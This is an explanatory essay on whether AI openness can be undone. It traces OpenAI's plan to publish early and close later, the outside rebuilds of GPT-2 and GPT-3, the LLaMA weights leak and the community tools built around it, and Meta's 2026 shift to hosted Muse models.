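# Can AI openness be taken back? What early publication and released models leave behind

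## What published AI work leaves behind, and the plan to open early and close later

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of releasing research papers, source code, data or trained models for others to use. A company may be only partly open, publishing a paper but keeping the code private, or releasing a trained model but not the data behind it. Companies also change how much they release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published most of its research in its early years and later kept much more of it private. Closing means deciding to stop publishing methods or releasing models. A developer that closes can withhold its future work, but it can't take back what other people have already copied or learned. The effect of closing therefore depends on how much that earlier material helps others catch up.

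### From data to weights

A language model is a program that produces text, and nearly everything it can do comes from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributors from more than 30 countries, divides this work into stages. Developers first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and put the rest into a standard form. Next, in pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, the training code compares the prediction with the real text, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. After trillions of fragments, these numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely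 harness the intelligence that pre-training produces.

Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers measure this effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used. They then train the model further on selected examples and with rewards for good answers, which turns the raw predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, writes code and refuses some requests. This stage takes less compute but a great deal of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

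Openness is hard to take back in large part because copying a model takes far less time and hardware than making one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download their weights. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about nine days for 10,000 of them. The resulting file is 60.8 gibibytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in about an hour and a half. The model can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

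### Methods, weights, people and tools

Openness leaves four sorts of thing in the world, and they behave quite differently once they are out.

Methods, such as a network design, a training procedure or a rule for how large a model to build, are the most diffuse thing that published work leaves behind. Anyone who reads the paper has the idea, and one reader's use of it doesn't limit another's. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may enjoy a short monopoly even after publishing. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna notes in *Clopen AI* (2016) that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper because they depend on fiddly settings and on the hardware. The originator keeps almost no control over a published method.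 The main exception is a patent, a legal claim that itself requires publication.

Important methods also seem to age slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let later models reach a given ability with less training compute. Two published advances accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Both are free to all, but they don't help everyone equally. In the team's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design was about 8-fold at a modest standard of performance and 29-fold at a stricter one, so developers with more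 compute benefited more from it. The experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million weights, and the 88% figure is extrapolated from them. The reconstruction also stops in 2023 and can count only published methods.

Weights, by contrast, can be copied exactly and used at once, but they fall behind newer models. The larger gpt-oss model has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so it lacks later information unless someone trains it further. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, also keeps advancing. On a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the best score was 150 in August 2025, when gpt-oss was released, and above 162 by June 2026. Users can slow this ageing by making derivatives, which are models produced by further training, compressing or merging a released one.

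A company that offers a hosted model, which runs only on the company's own computers, can watch for abuse, limit use, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over every downloaded copy. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that once the weights are out, it can neither add protections nor revoke access. It still has a licence and a usage policy, but these restrain only people who are willing to follow them.

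Published papers leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by working together and that nobody has fully written down. People take it with them when they change jobs, and Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns as an important route by which ideas spread. This route is slow because a person can work in only one or two places at a time, and a researcher's know-how stays current only while he or she works near the frontier. Employers control it mostly with money. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released in litigation and by the company, include a warning that co-founder Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk, another co-founder, on the day OpenAI launched in December 2015. Altman said the rival laboratory DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding member's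 salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore such offers. Its offer letters also came with a confidentiality agreement, which may stop departing staff from taking documents but can do little to stop them from using what they remember about which experiments failed.

The last things left behind are tools and the communities that maintain them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with PyTorch, an open-source framework for building neural networks, and with two other public tools, Triton and Flash Attention, that make the chips run faster. Such software is as easy to copy as weights, but it becomes less useful if nobody adapts it to new hardware. The community does this work and can continue after the original sponsor loses interest. If the sponsor stops contributing or puts future versions under a stricter licence, users can keep the old version on the old terms. A similar community has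 formed around released models. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the number of open-weight models and the number of organisations making them have both grown faster since 2023 than the same figures for closed models.

### The plan to open early and close later

OpenAI's founders discussed limits on openness before they had a laboratory. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that they have an ongoing conversation about what the group should and shouldn't open-source. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But around the launch that December, he told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

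The essayist Scott Alexander replied to that promise in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a careful developer who works out the principles of a powerful AI, publishes them, and waits to build it until safety testing is finished. A careless developer downloads the plans and builds it first. On this view, publication lets the most careless person in the world determine how soon the AI is built.

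On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous. The copy published by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", evidently Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, answered the same day. Sutskever agreed with the worry if AI might leap quickly from modest to overwhelming ability and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Openness would then help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. So as AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup".

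Sutskever also gave a reason for sharing everything in the meantime, calling it the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) published the email itself while defending a lawsuit by Musk, so its authenticity is not in doubt, but the post's main text ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment. Bostrom observed that AI researchers like employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A laboratory that opens in order to hire therefore gives away methods permanently to attract people it may not be able to keep.

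The public version of the plan was milder. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In the charter it adopted in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected to share more safety, policy and standards research, so it planned to close selectively. The charter doesn't specify when OpenAI should start publishing less, which is a little odd, because another clause does set a threshold. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building highly autonomous AI first, and said a typical condition would be the rival having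 a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Without a trigger, it is hard to tell whether a closing was planned or just convenient. Some observers quoted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* noted that secrecy began around the time models became commercially valuable. OpenAI's view of danger has also shifted. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model OpenAI withheld in 2019, was misplaced. He also reserved the right to change OpenAI's positions as it learns more.

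Bostrom gave the most careful defence of the plan in a 2017 paper. He concluded that openness is mostly good in the short term, because existing techniques reach more users at low cost and progress probably speeds up a little. The long-term effects were much harder to judge. His main worry was that if everyone has the same algorithms, the race to build very advanced AI becomes closer, leaving the leader no time to pause. If a control mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished, a leader with rivals close behind would have to skip that work or give up the lead. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI, and it lets outsiders with fewer blind spots examine a project's safety.

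A project could collect the benefits of openness early and switch to secrecy "at the appropriate time". If the critical stage is far off, anything released today would probably have spread by then anyway, so releasing it does not make the final race tighter. Bostrom had two reservations about this plan. A policy that the developer can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the fruits of advanced AI, so it offers nothing to people who favour openness as a safeguard against monopoly. He also noted, in an endnote, that if moving from closed to open is easier than moving from open to closed, starting open gives up some freedom to change policy later.

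### The argument from irreversibility

The endnote leads to a more general objection to the whole plan:

1. Nobody can recall what is already public.
2. Others can rebuild the frontier from what is public.
3. So closing later changes little.

Premise 1 is close to true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of released weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the report's experts consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Published methods are even harder to withdraw because there is no file to take down.

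Premise 2, by contrast, is an empirical claim about what a competent outsider can do with public materials, and whether it holds may depend on the date, the outsider's budget and the type of model. Some evidence supports it. The design of gpt-oss is largely assembled from published parts, and the most valuable methods in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues were public. Outsiders can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This works even when the stronger model is closed, provided that its owner sells access to it.

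There are limits to what publication and released models give others. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it can spread the frontier's abilities but cannot by itself advance them. A paper doesn't provide compute, and developers often publish only the easier part of their method. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss details the architecture but describes the data only as trillions of tokens (fragments of text) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and the later training only as similar to that of an earlier closed model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share even a curve showing how well their models predict text after pre-training.

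One way to test premise 2 is to look at the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of equal measured ability. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put this lag at less than a year, which shows that the frontier does not stay exclusive for long. But the short lag does not show that anyone rebuilt the frontier from public materials alone, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which made some of the strongest open-weight models, have their own research staff and private methods.

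Even if premise 2 holds, the conclusion follows only if rebuilding is quick. In Bostrom's example, the leader has enough time for six months of safety work if an outsider needs nine months to rebuild, but not if the outsider needs only three. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) accordingly treats the effect of withholding as a delay that differs from one actor to another. The objection is also in some tension with Bostrom's defence of the plan. Both rely on ideas spreading, but if early ideas spread so readily that publishing them has no downside, late ideas may spread readily too, and the secret phase would protect less than the plan requires. The plan works best if early work leaks easily and late work does not. That could be true if, for instance, late work depends more on compute and tacit knowledge, but it needs evidence.

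### Which way the staging runs, and what closing can still stop

Staged openness is a plan to change how much a developer shares over time, in either direction. In a closed-then-open plan, the developer starts with restricted access and widens it as evidence comes in, and can still stop at any step before the last. OpenAI eventually did this with GPT-2, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar for today's models, with decisions about releasing weights based on demonstrated safety. In an open-then-closed plan, the developer gives up part of that choice at the first step, because if the early release turns out to have been a mistake, the developer can only decline to make the next one.

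Starting closed and opening later is not necessarily the better plan, because waiting forgoes the early benefits that Bostrom described, including outside scrutiny, and a company that earns money from secrecy may never open. But the two plans are not symmetrical, and a successful staged release is not evidence that a staged withdrawal would work.

The public stock is all the methods, weights, data and tools that are publicly available at a given date. A developer that opens early and closes later can stop adding to this stock, but closing does not remove what is already in it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build fully open models, describes the effect on users. An organisation that relies on someone else's open weights can keep using its existing copy and train it further. If the releases stop, though, it may reach a "dead end", because rebuilding the model with different data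 or a different design takes materials and recipes that the original developer never released.

Premise 1 of the objection is therefore about what has already been released, while the case for closing is about future releases. How much it matters that a lab withholds new work depends on how fast existing releases lose value as the frontier advances, and on who else is still releasing. OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025, but the stock of open models grew throughout that period because Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others released their own.

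## How GPT-2 was rebuilt while OpenAI withheld it

GPT-2 was an early test of whether outsiders could rebuild a leading model from public materials. In 2019 OpenAI described the model in detail but withheld the full version for almost nine months. In the meantime, several groups rebuilt it using published methods and public tools, without access to the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the episode as the standard example of delaying release as a policy tool.

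### What OpenAI published and what it kept

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only the smallest of four versions, along with code for generating text. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

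The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), disclosed much more. It listed the number and width of the layers in each version and the changes made to OpenAI's previous model. It also explained how the researchers had collected the training text, called WebText. They took every link posted on Reddit before 2018 that had earned at least three points from users, about 45 million links. After extracting the text and removing duplicates and Wikipedia pages, they had 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. The paper gave less detail about the rest of the cleaning.

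OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications. In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing the next larger model and sharing the two largest with selected partners.

| Weights | Layers | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Public release |
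|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 46.0% | 37.5 | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 24 | 55.5% | 26.4 | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 36 | 60.1% | 22.1 | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 48 | 63.2% | 17.5 | November 2019 |

LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, with passages chosen so that a person needs a long stretch of context to guess the word. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. By August, anyone could download a model that scored within about three percentage points of the full GPT-2 on LAMBADA, although the gap in perplexity was still considerable.

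### Rebuilding the model from the paper

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to try rebuilding GPT-2 in public. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy announced a rebuild of the full-size model and promised to release it on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy decided against releasing it after discussions with other researchers, according to OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

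The model was also weaker than Leahy had thought. Leahy had matched OpenAI's amount of hardware, followed the paper as closely as possible, and assumed that the result would be equally good. In an *Addendum*, Leahy admitted making several beginner's mistakes when testing the model, such as letting training data mix with the test data. With OpenAI's help, Leahy then found that the rebuild was weaker than the original. A published design and enough chips were evidently not sufficient to match GPT-2, as one would expect if part of the skill is tacit.

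In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released OpenGPT-2, a model the size of the full GPT-2, for anyone to download. They had just finished master's degrees at Brown University and had no previous experience with language models. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, explains how they replaced each part that OpenAI had withheld.

They adapted their training code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover had been trained on a similar amount of text, so they kept most of its settings. The encoder that splits text into tokens came from OpenAI, which had released it with the smaller models.

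Rebuilding the dataset took more work. The pair started from a public archive of Reddit posts and followed the links that had more than three upvotes. They removed Wikipedia, kept only pages in English, and dropped documents that overlapped too heavily with others or were shorter than 128 tokens. They couldn't tell whether these filters matched OpenAI's, and they tried repeatedly to contact the GPT-2 team without success. A sample of WebText that OpenAI published later included documents as short as 40 tokens, so at least one filter was different.

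Google provided the computing through a research programme. Gokaslan and colleagues valued it at about $50,000 and noted that slower training would have been cheaper. They reported that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the test datasets. This is decent evidence that the two models predicted text about equally well, though it doesn't establish that they wrote equally convincing text.

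Several groups besides the Brown students could rebuild GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that none had released a full-size version. By then, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion weights. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute had chosen to withhold their own larger models.

For about six months, then, a full-size GPT-2 stayed off the internet in large part because other developers held back. OpenAI deserves some credit, because its example and its conversations with other groups encouraged caution. But restraint fails as soon as one capable group disagrees, as Gokaslan and Cohen did. They thought that a great many people could repeat their work, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI also had trouble learning about such efforts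 in advance. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", since laboratories usually keep results private until they publish.

Outsiders built OpenWebText as a public substitute for the data OpenAI had withheld, and it was still widely used four years later. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it was the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in a month. Gokaslan attributed this to OpenAI never having released the original. Facebook's researchers used OpenWebText in developing their language model RoBERTa, and OpenAI then built its detector for GPT-2's output on RoBERTa.

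### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-weight model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019), 264 days after the announcement and more than two months after OpenGPT-2. Its two main reasons were that the weights would help researchers detect GPT-2's output and that completing the planned sequence would give later developers a full example of a staged release. It released the model even though others had released larger ones since August.

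According to the report by Solaiman and colleagues, motivated people could replicate the larger versions of GPT-2 whatever OpenAI decided, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions. "Security through obscurity" was therefore no longer a valid strategy.

OpenAI also had some evidence about the danger. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the version already public, while the version before that scored 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

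OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. Its staff watched public forums, including ones with a history of spreading disinformation, and saw some talk of misuse. They attributed the talk to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning.

It is hard to say whether staging the release prevented harm or GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation looks more likely for casual misuse, because a nearly equivalent model had been public since August without obvious ill effects. Misuse by skilled groups is harder to judge. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and it conceded that monitoring forums would reveal little about what such actors were doing. They were also the actors best able to build their own copy. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release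 to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill, who, as far as anyone could see, weren't about to do much with the model.

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI itself cited detection as a reason for the final release. But OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May and given four research institutions access to the larger ones, so detection research did not have to wait until November.

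Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise in the same article as a precedent for handling riskier research later. By 2024 he was warier, and in a look back at GPT-2 he described using imagined future risks to justify present policy as a big problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the passage in *3rd June 2024*.

### Why GPT-3 took longer

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a detailed paper and offered the model as a hosted service, but never released the weights. No pair of students reproduced GPT-3 within six months, as had happened with GPT-2.

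The researcher Ben Cottier examined what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of nine models. The answer depends on who was trying. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after only seven months, but kept it private. Public substitutes took about two years, and each had shortcomings:

- EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy had co-founded, set out to replicate GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's number.
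- Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by Cottier's count. It matched GPT-3 in size, but researchers had to apply for the full weights.
- BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face with French public funding, followed with BLOOM in the summer of 2022. Anyone could download it. It resembled GPT-3 in size and purpose but was not a copy.

Cottier originally counted OPT as a successful replication of GPT-3, which the study defined as a model with an identical design and benchmark scores within 2% of the original. Readers objected that OPT was much worse in practice, and Cottier conceded that it probably shouldn't have counted. Cottier also concluded, with 90% confidence, that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 in mid-November 2022. The often-quoted figure of 23 months is therefore, if anything, too short.

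The main obstacle was compute. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that all the compute for the project, including experiments and failed attempts, cost about $49 million. In a typical project of this kind, compute cost roughly 16 times as much as salaries, with a plausible range of 3 to 81 times. A research grant of computing time had been enough to rebuild GPT-2.

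Engineering skill was the second-largest obstacle. A team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more, particularly in keeping large training runs efficient and finding faults in them. A larger budget could make up for some lack of skill. With about $10 million for compute, four people with that much combined experience could afford some waste and a few failures. With $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world had the talent and hardware to succeed. Data and algorithms were much smaller obstacles, since collecting the raw training text cost perhaps $660,000 and most of the necessary ideas were public.

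These barriers kept out students, small companies and independent groups. Cottier was 85% confident that in the first two years only companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one, had publicly built a model of this class. The barriers did little to hold back DeepMind or Google, which already had the engineers, data and chips. OpenAI's publications showed them how useful such a model would be and how predictably larger models improved, which they had not appreciated before.

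Keeping the whole result secret might therefore have delayed the strongest rivals, though withholding the weights did not. Cottier guessed that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling, it would have taken another six months (range 1 to 18) for anyone else to discover either the model's abilities or the scaling rules behind them. This is one researcher's judgement from a handful of cases, and I would not rely on the exact number. But Cottier also ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor that sped up its imitators, which suggests that a developer deciding what to close should consider announcements and demonstrations too.

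### How the price of a rebuild fell

The cost of rebuilding a model falls over time. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, showed how to train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *28th May 2024*). He used a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips and 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

That result gives a rough estimate of what the full model would cost to train. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The largest GPT-2 has about 12 times as many weights as the smallest, and a common version of the Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens per weight, or about 31 billion tokens for the largest model. At Karpathy's prices, training it would cost a little under $800, compared with $50,000 in 2019. The same calculation gives about $1,700 for a small GPT-3 model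 with 350 million weights trained on 300 billion tokens, reasonably close to Karpathy's estimate of $2,000.

Better chips account for part of this roughly sixtyfold fall. The A100 can be up to six times as efficient as the V100, the chip OpenAI used for GPT-3. If the gain was similar here, better software and training methods, better data, and differences in how the two projects priced their computing would have to explain the remaining reduction, which is about tenfold. The pricing differences could be substantial, because Gokaslan and colleagues estimated the cost of a fast, convenient setup. Ready-made data saved Karpathy from scraping and filtering millions of pages, but we can't tell from these two runs how much compute it saved.

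The contributions are easier to separate for GPT-3. Cottier estimated that OPT's final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of the cost of GPT-3's, and better chips explain most of the difference. The Chinchilla rule would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-3's ability by a further factor of three, but DeepMind didn't publish it until March 2022, too late for OPT. Free software for training across many chips also made the engineering easier.

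Most people, however, never had to pay for training. Cottier estimated that once BLOOM's weights were public, a very good computer science graduate with one relevant course and three months to prepare could run the model independently. Generating 150 million words would take a day and cost about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 for the same amount of text from OpenAI's hosted GPT-3. The expense of training had delayed a public substitute for about two years, but that barrier disappeared once one well-funded group released its weights.

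## What became of the Llama community when Meta closed its best models

The people who copied GPT-2 had to rebuild a model they had never had. Developers who used Llama, the language models made by Facebook's owner Meta, already had the weights and had built a great deal on them when Meta stopped releasing its best models. Meta offered the first version only to approved researchers in February 2023, but it leaked within about a week, and Meta later chose to give away its successors. In April 2026 Meta closed its leading model, and from August it partly reopened.

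### The leak of the first LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published a paper and the code for running the models, but sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. The models were unusually good for their size because Meta had trained them on much more text than other developers used for models that small. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat the far larger GPT-3 on most tests.

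On 3 March somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. A user then proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-hosting site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and said it stood by how it shared models with researchers.

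Meta also sent takedown requests. In late March, GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights after Meta complained under American copyright law. But the torrent kept running, and copies in a more convenient format stayed on Hugging Face for months.

The licence probably had more effect than the takedowns, at least on people with reputations to protect. University researchers who improved LLaMA could not lawfully publish a complete model, so several published "delta weights", the differences between their model's weights and Meta's. Users had to combine these with the original weights, which was a small extra step because anyone could find them.

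Legal substitutes for the smaller versions also came quickly. On 5 May the start-up MosaicML released MPT-7B, which roughly matched the smallest LLaMA and allowed commercial use. Training it took nine and a half days and cost about $200,000. In June two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released OpenLLaMA. They trained it on RedPajama, a public dataset that other groups had built by following the description in Meta's paper. Producing a rival to the largest LLaMA required a richer sponsor, and Falcon-40B came from an institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi.

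Most of this stopped mattering on 18 July, when Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and it barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model. The leak had made an earlier Meta model available to anyone about four and a half months before this release.

### Small additions to an expensive model

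Those months were enough for a community to form. A week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a compact program that could run LLaMA on a laptop's main processor. Until then, running such a model usually required a data-centre chip and a lot of supporting software. Gerganov also rounded each weight from 16 bits to 4, which made the model slightly less accurate but shrank the smallest LLaMA from about 13 gigabytes to 4, small enough to fit in a laptop's memory. Within days, people were running it on a phone and, at about ten seconds per token, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

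LLaMA could continue a passage of text but was poor at following instructions. On 13 March a team at Stanford University released Alpaca, which partly fixed this. The team started from 175 tasks written by people and had one of OpenAI's hosted models produce 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. It then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for three hours on eight A100 chips, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison with the same OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Five of Alpaca's student authors did the judging, so the result is only a rough guide.

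Researchers based mainly at Berkeley followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, and training the 13-billion-weight version cost around $300. They used GPT-4 to grade both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna earned about 90% of ChatGPT's score. The researchers described this evaluation as unscientific.

Both projects were cheap because they used distillation to build on a model that somebody else had paid to train. Training Alpaca took 24 chip-hours. Meta had spent 82,432 chip-hours, on the same type of chip, pre-training the LLaMA model that Alpaca was built on, about 3,400 times as much.

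Cheap fine-tuning also improved models less than the early scores suggested. In May 2023 another Berkeley team, Gudibande and colleagues, published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained a range of models on ChatGPT's output and found that the models picked up its confident style but gained little in factual accuracy or in skills that the examples didn't cover. Starting from a better base model helped much more. If that is right, volunteers could make a released model more usable and adapt it to particular jobs, but they needed someone with a large budget to supply the next one.

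### Why the tools work with any supplier's model

The Llama community could switch to models from other developers. A released model consists mainly of large tables of numbers, with a short description of the number of layers, the width of each, and how to split text into tokens. Nearly all language models are transformers and combine their numbers in much the same order. Code written to run one can usually run another with modest changes, and many later models copied Llama's layout so closely that they needed almost none.

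Shared file formats made switching even easier. In August 2023 the llama.cpp project introduced GGUF, a format that puts the weights, the token list and a description of the model into one file, so a program can read how to run the model from that file. Hugging Face, the main hub for models, accepts uploads from any developer and records which base model a derivative came from.

Much the same happened with serving software, which lets one set of chips answer many users at once. Berkeley researchers released vLLM in June 2023, after using it to offer Vicuna to the public on a limited budget. Both vLLM and llama.cpp can accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so developers can often switch an application from one supplier's model to another's by changing the address and model name.

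A derivative is less portable because further training adjusts one particular set of weights, and nobody can transfer those adjustments from a Llama model to a Chinese one. But the examples and the training script carry over, and at Alpaca's prices, running them again on a new base costs little. So the community's lasting possessions were its tools, datasets and experience, while the weights could be replaced. A supplier that closed its models could not take the tools away or expect users to wait for it.

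Meta itself came to depend on these tools, including llama.cpp, which Gerganov had written for weights that most of its first users weren't supposed to have. When Meta released an open-weight model in October 2026, it listed llama.cpp, vLLM and several others as ways to run the model.

### How Meta closed and partly reopened

For a few years Meta had good commercial reasons to give models away. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained them in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so free release cost it little, and a widely used open model protected it from depending on a rival's closed one. But Zuckerberg had never promised to keep releasing models indefinitely. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities were different in kind and releasing it seemed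 irresponsible. He gave no test for recognising such a change, and OpenAI's charter had not included one either.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta held back the largest version it had announced. That summer it hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, and began rebuilding its AI work from scratch. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a memo dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he acknowledged that the policy might change but played down the significance, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

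Meta's shift to closed models came with Muse Spark. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push into AI. People could use the model on Meta's website and app, and selected customers could build on it, but nobody could download it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the safety testing at length but did not explain why the company was withholding the weights.

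In the same announcement, Meta said its new training recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, its earlier open-weight model, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Meta estimated this from a series of small models, and Maverick may be a weak baseline that makes the gain look larger. Even so, the gain in algorithmic efficiency is large, and it matters more to outsiders than the loss of one model because they can't recover the recipe from the Llama 4 weights.

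Meta went on to make a separate decision about each new model:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Hosted only |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Weights released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted, with no decision on the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Hosted only |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Weights released under Meta's own licence |

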